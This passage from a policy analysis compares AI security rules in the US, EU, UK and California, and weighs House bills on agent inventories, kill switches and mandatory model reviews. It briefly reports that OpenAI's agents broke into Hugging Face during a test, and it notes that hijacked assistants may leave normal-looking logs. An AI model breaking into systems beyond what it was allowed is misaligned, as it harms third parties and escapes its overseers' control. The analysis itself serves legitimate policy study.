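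Mandatory standards would hurt small developers most. Suppose that following a standard costs $200,000 a year in logging, testing and paperwork, whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million and 0.01% for one that earns $2 billion. ACT, a trade group for app makers also known as the App Association, was the only one of the 80 or so commenters to raise the problem directly with NIST. It warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers. For example, Amazon could easily meet a requirement for staff to watch every agent around the clock, but a firm of five people could not.

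A standard can also favour companies that already build their products the way it describes. Wallsten and Oh Lam take this risk seriously but doubt that large firms have captured the process so far. The comments came from companies that make models, identity systems, cloud services, monitoring tools and sandboxes, and no part of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the whole framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about the choice of a standard. Several companies want their own method of identifying agents to become the basis for everyone's, and the designer of whichever method NIST chose would gain a lasting advantage.

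The Stop Rogue AI Act gave an early sign of this three months after the Institute published its analysis. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. GoDaddy sells web domains and had proposed a naming service for agents that uses those domains. Infoblox sells software for managing the domain name system, the internet's address book, and praised the bill for promoting agent discovery methods built on that system. Both companies also called for open standards that work with any vendor's products. The domain name system may well be a good choice, since everyone already uses it and nobody owns it. But an open standard can bring in customers for the firms that sell services around it, and NIST would do well to test an alternative before choosing.

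These are weak arguments against standards, because a market without them also has barriers. A small developer may have to satisfy 50 services that each check agents differently. They better support rules that require a result, such as being able to shut an agent off within minutes, and leave the method open.

### What other governments require

The European Union has the broadest binding law, the AI Act. It requires "high-risk" systems to be secure enough for their purpose and to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must address threats including data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge whether someone qualifies for benefits. An AI assistant used in this work might be exempt if it only does preparatory tasks such as drafting, but the exception doesn't cover systems that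 build profiles of people.

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reported that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Companies and regulators were still waiting for technical standards explaining what "appropriate" security means. This delay is fairly good evidence for Burlison's worry about speed.

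Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Theft of model weights is therefore one of the few AI security problems now covered by a binding rule in a large economy.

The United Kingdom began with advice. *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), by CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that providers take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, restrict what an AI component can do to other systems, make the safest setting the default and supply good audit logs at no extra charge. In January 2025 the British government turned this approach into a voluntary code with 13 principles, from making staff aware of threats to disposing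 safely of old models. ETSI, a European standards body, then based a technical specification and later a European standard on the code.

The British code is voluntary, but a hospital can now cite a standard by number in a contract, which is much easier than explaining 13 principles to a vendor's lawyers. The code has gone through part of the process that Wallsten and Oh Lam describe without any law requiring it.

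Some American states have passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report critical safety incidents. Like the reporting rule in Biden's order on AI, it sets no minimum standard of protection, but the public can read the developers' descriptions of their protections. Illinois has passed a law on outside audits.

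| Place | Instrument | Force | What it covers on security | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resistance to poisoning, evasion and other attacks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, most powerful general models | AI Act | Binding since August 2025 | Protection of the model and its infrastructure | The same |
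| UK | Code of practice and ETSI standard | Voluntary | 13 principles over a system's whole life | None |
| California | Frontier AI act | Binding since January 2026 | Published account of how the developer protects weights | $1 million per violation |
| US, federal | White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None |

The EU caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of the two amounts. This addresses part of the App Association's complaint, but most small firms would worry more about the cost of complying than about the fine.

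A regulator that already supervises an industry can move faster than a legislature. According to PYMNTS, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. A supervisor could just as easily ask how a bank protects its own AI agents.

Congress may limit how far American states can regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. A single national rule would save companies the work of complying with many state rules.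 But if it capped protection, it would also stop states from trying measures such as audits, and states are now doing most of the experimenting.

### The House bills

On 18 November 2026, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee announced four bills on AI and cybersecurity. The most important one for the benefits office is the AI INSIGHT Act, from Matt Van Epps of Tennessee. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* gives its full name as the Improving Nonhuman-Agent Security, Identification, Governance, Handling and Traceability Act. It would require civilian agencies to identify the AI agents on their networks and to monitor and control what those agents can reach. ExecutiveGov quotes Van Epps calling each agent "a new potential target for adversaries", so the bill is more plainly on the Secure side than anything in Executive Order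 14409.

CISA would give agencies guidance, technical support and operational help. Van Epps said that agencies would be able to see which agents they have, limit each to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off. Much of this repeats what a careful agency would already do under SP 800-53. The law's main addition would be the inventory, since an office can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. A later president would also find the law hard to drop, as with any statute. Depending on how the final text defines an agent, the bill might not cover the benefits assistant until the office lets it act by itself.

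The other three bills concern government institutions. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those that involve AI. The board could not regulate anyone or assign legal liability, which should make companies more willing to talk to it but would leave them free to ignore its advice. The BRIDGE AI Act would set up a trial programme to bring AI specialists, whom the agency needs, into CISA from universities, companies and national laboratories. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as the lead agency for the information technology industry.

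The table compares them with some of the other proposals before Congress.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | What it would do | Protects AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI INSIGHT Act | Introduced 18 November | Agencies identify, limit and monitor their agents | Yes |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Introduced 18 November | Board investigates major incidents | Indirectly |
| BRIDGE AI Act | Announced 18 November | CISA recruits AI specialists | Indirectly |
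| SECURE IT Act | Announced 18 November | Confirms Homeland Security's role for the IT industry | Indirectly |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced 9 September | NIST standards for agents, binding through purchasing | Yes |
| CISA Securing AI Task Force Act | Reintroduced 8 October | CISA coordinates its work on AI security | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November | NSA reviews powerful models before release | Mostly protects others from AI |
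| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Mostly protects others from AI |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Published safety frameworks, civil penalties | Partly |

The American AI Security Act, also from Gottheimer and Lawler, would replace the voluntary early access in Executive Order 14409 with a mandatory review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

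As written, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the breach that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a model the company had not released.

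None of the four November bills seems to have moved since. The House Homeland Security Committee's list of cybersecurity news up to 3 December includes a coming hearing on AI threats but no vote on the bills, though the list may be incomplete. The deadline is a bigger problem, because any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

They would start again in a different Congress. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, is likely to chair the Homeland Security Committee (Bazail-Eimil and Miller, *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*). He co-sponsors the CISA Securing AI Task Force Act. Its task force would also look for gaps in CISA's workforce and brief Congress twice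 a year (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*). His bill and the AI INSIGHT Act would be fairly easy to combine, and neither imposes much on private companies.

To pass a law requiring security for AI systems, Democrats would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers (290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate). Trump ruled out using Order 14409 as a basis for licensing and chose a voluntary accord in September. There is some room for agreement, because the Republican Obernolte signed a letter calling for action, and his earlier draft bill with Trahan would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would also have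 given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, while keeping its security guidelines voluntary.

### Have binding rules made systems safer?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether legal requirements make AI systems more secure. The EU's main security duties haven't taken effect, California's law is less than a year old, and the accord is too new to have produced comparable audits. The best evidence comes from older cybersecurity rules, and it is mixed.

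State laws on data breaches are probably the best-studied example. Starting in 2003, American states required companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Because the states acted at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare identity theft before and after each law. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The laws were cheap and achieved this modest gain by making companies disclose failures, without telling them which safeguards to buy.

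In 2021 CISA gave civilian federal agencies fixed dates for repairing flaws that attackers were known to be using. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, later found that federal agencies met those dates noticeably more often than organisations the order didn't bind. This is what one would expect if the order worked, though agencies differ from those organisations in other ways, and prompt patching doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

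The federal law on agencies' own security is less encouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, put federal information security on its list of high-risk problems in 1997 and has kept it there since, although Congress first passed the law in 2002. Agencies might have done worse without it, but a general duty to manage risk, backed by a great deal of paperwork, didn't solve the problem.

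The difference is probably how easily an outsider can check compliance. An outsider can check whether an agency patched a server by the deadline or whether a company told its customers about a leak, but people can argue for years about whether an agency managed its risks "adequately." Several AI safeguards are as easy to check as a patch, including an office's list of its AI agents, the limits on which records each agent can open, and the time staff take to shut one off.

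Resistance to prompt injection is harder to require by law, because no vendor knows how to guarantee it and no test can show that a model has it. A law that demanded it would either punish careful companies or, more likely, lead regulators to accept weak tests. Breach notification rules are easier to apply to AI systems, but an office can't report a leak it hasn't noticed, and a hijacked assistant may leave logs that look normal.
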